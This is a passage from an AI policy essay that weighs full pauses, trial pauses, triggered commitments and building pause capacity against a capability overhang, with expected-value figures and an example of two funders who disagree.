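| Full pause now | +6 | −5 | 33% |
| Trial pause, always stopped in time | +6 | −1 | 60% |
| Trial pause, stopped in time half the time | +6 | −3 | 43% |
| Pause only if evidence points to a mild overhang | +4.8 | −1 | 47% |

A trial is the best choice when it quickly shows whether the action works and somebody is willing and able to stop it. A pause is harder to try out than it looks, because an overhang builds up gradually. The first months may reveal little, and ending the trial suddenly could itself cause the jump in capabilities. The legislature should therefore decide before the trial begins how to end it. Information security and disclosure rules are easier to try out, though nobody can take back figures once a company has published them.

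A triggered commitment is better when acting too early would do harm, good evidence is likely to arrive in time, and the parties don't trust each other to decide fairly once it does. The trigger has to be observable, and whoever measures it shouldn't benefit from the result. For example, a law could require a company to reduce its research compute if auditors found that AI systems were doing more than a certain share of the research. Carlsmith would let the safety standards for further development change if projects outside the agreement were catching up, because a rule that made sense with a two-year lead may be harmful once the lead shrinks to two months.

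A promise to act if some condition is met is weak on its own, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its commitment to pause. Such a promise is more reliable if someone else can enforce it, and it can't be kept if nobody has built the means to carry it out. So verified disclosure and a working way to slow or stop AI development often need to be in place first.

When nobody can wait for evidence or reverse the action, a single robust action is usually the safest choice. It is also useful when people are sure of their views but disagree. Suppose one funder puts the probability of a severe overhang at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.7. The first values a pause at 4.9 and the second at −1.7. If they spend equal amounts on campaigns for and against a pause, the campaigns may cancel out and neither funder gains anything. If both pay to build the ability to pause instead, the first expects 2.8 and the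 second 1.6.

The second funder may fear that a government with the ability to pause would use it in the wrong case. She would still expect some benefit if the chance of that mistake under a severe overhang was below 38%. The first funder could persuade her by accepting strict terms on when a pause may begin and how it must end.
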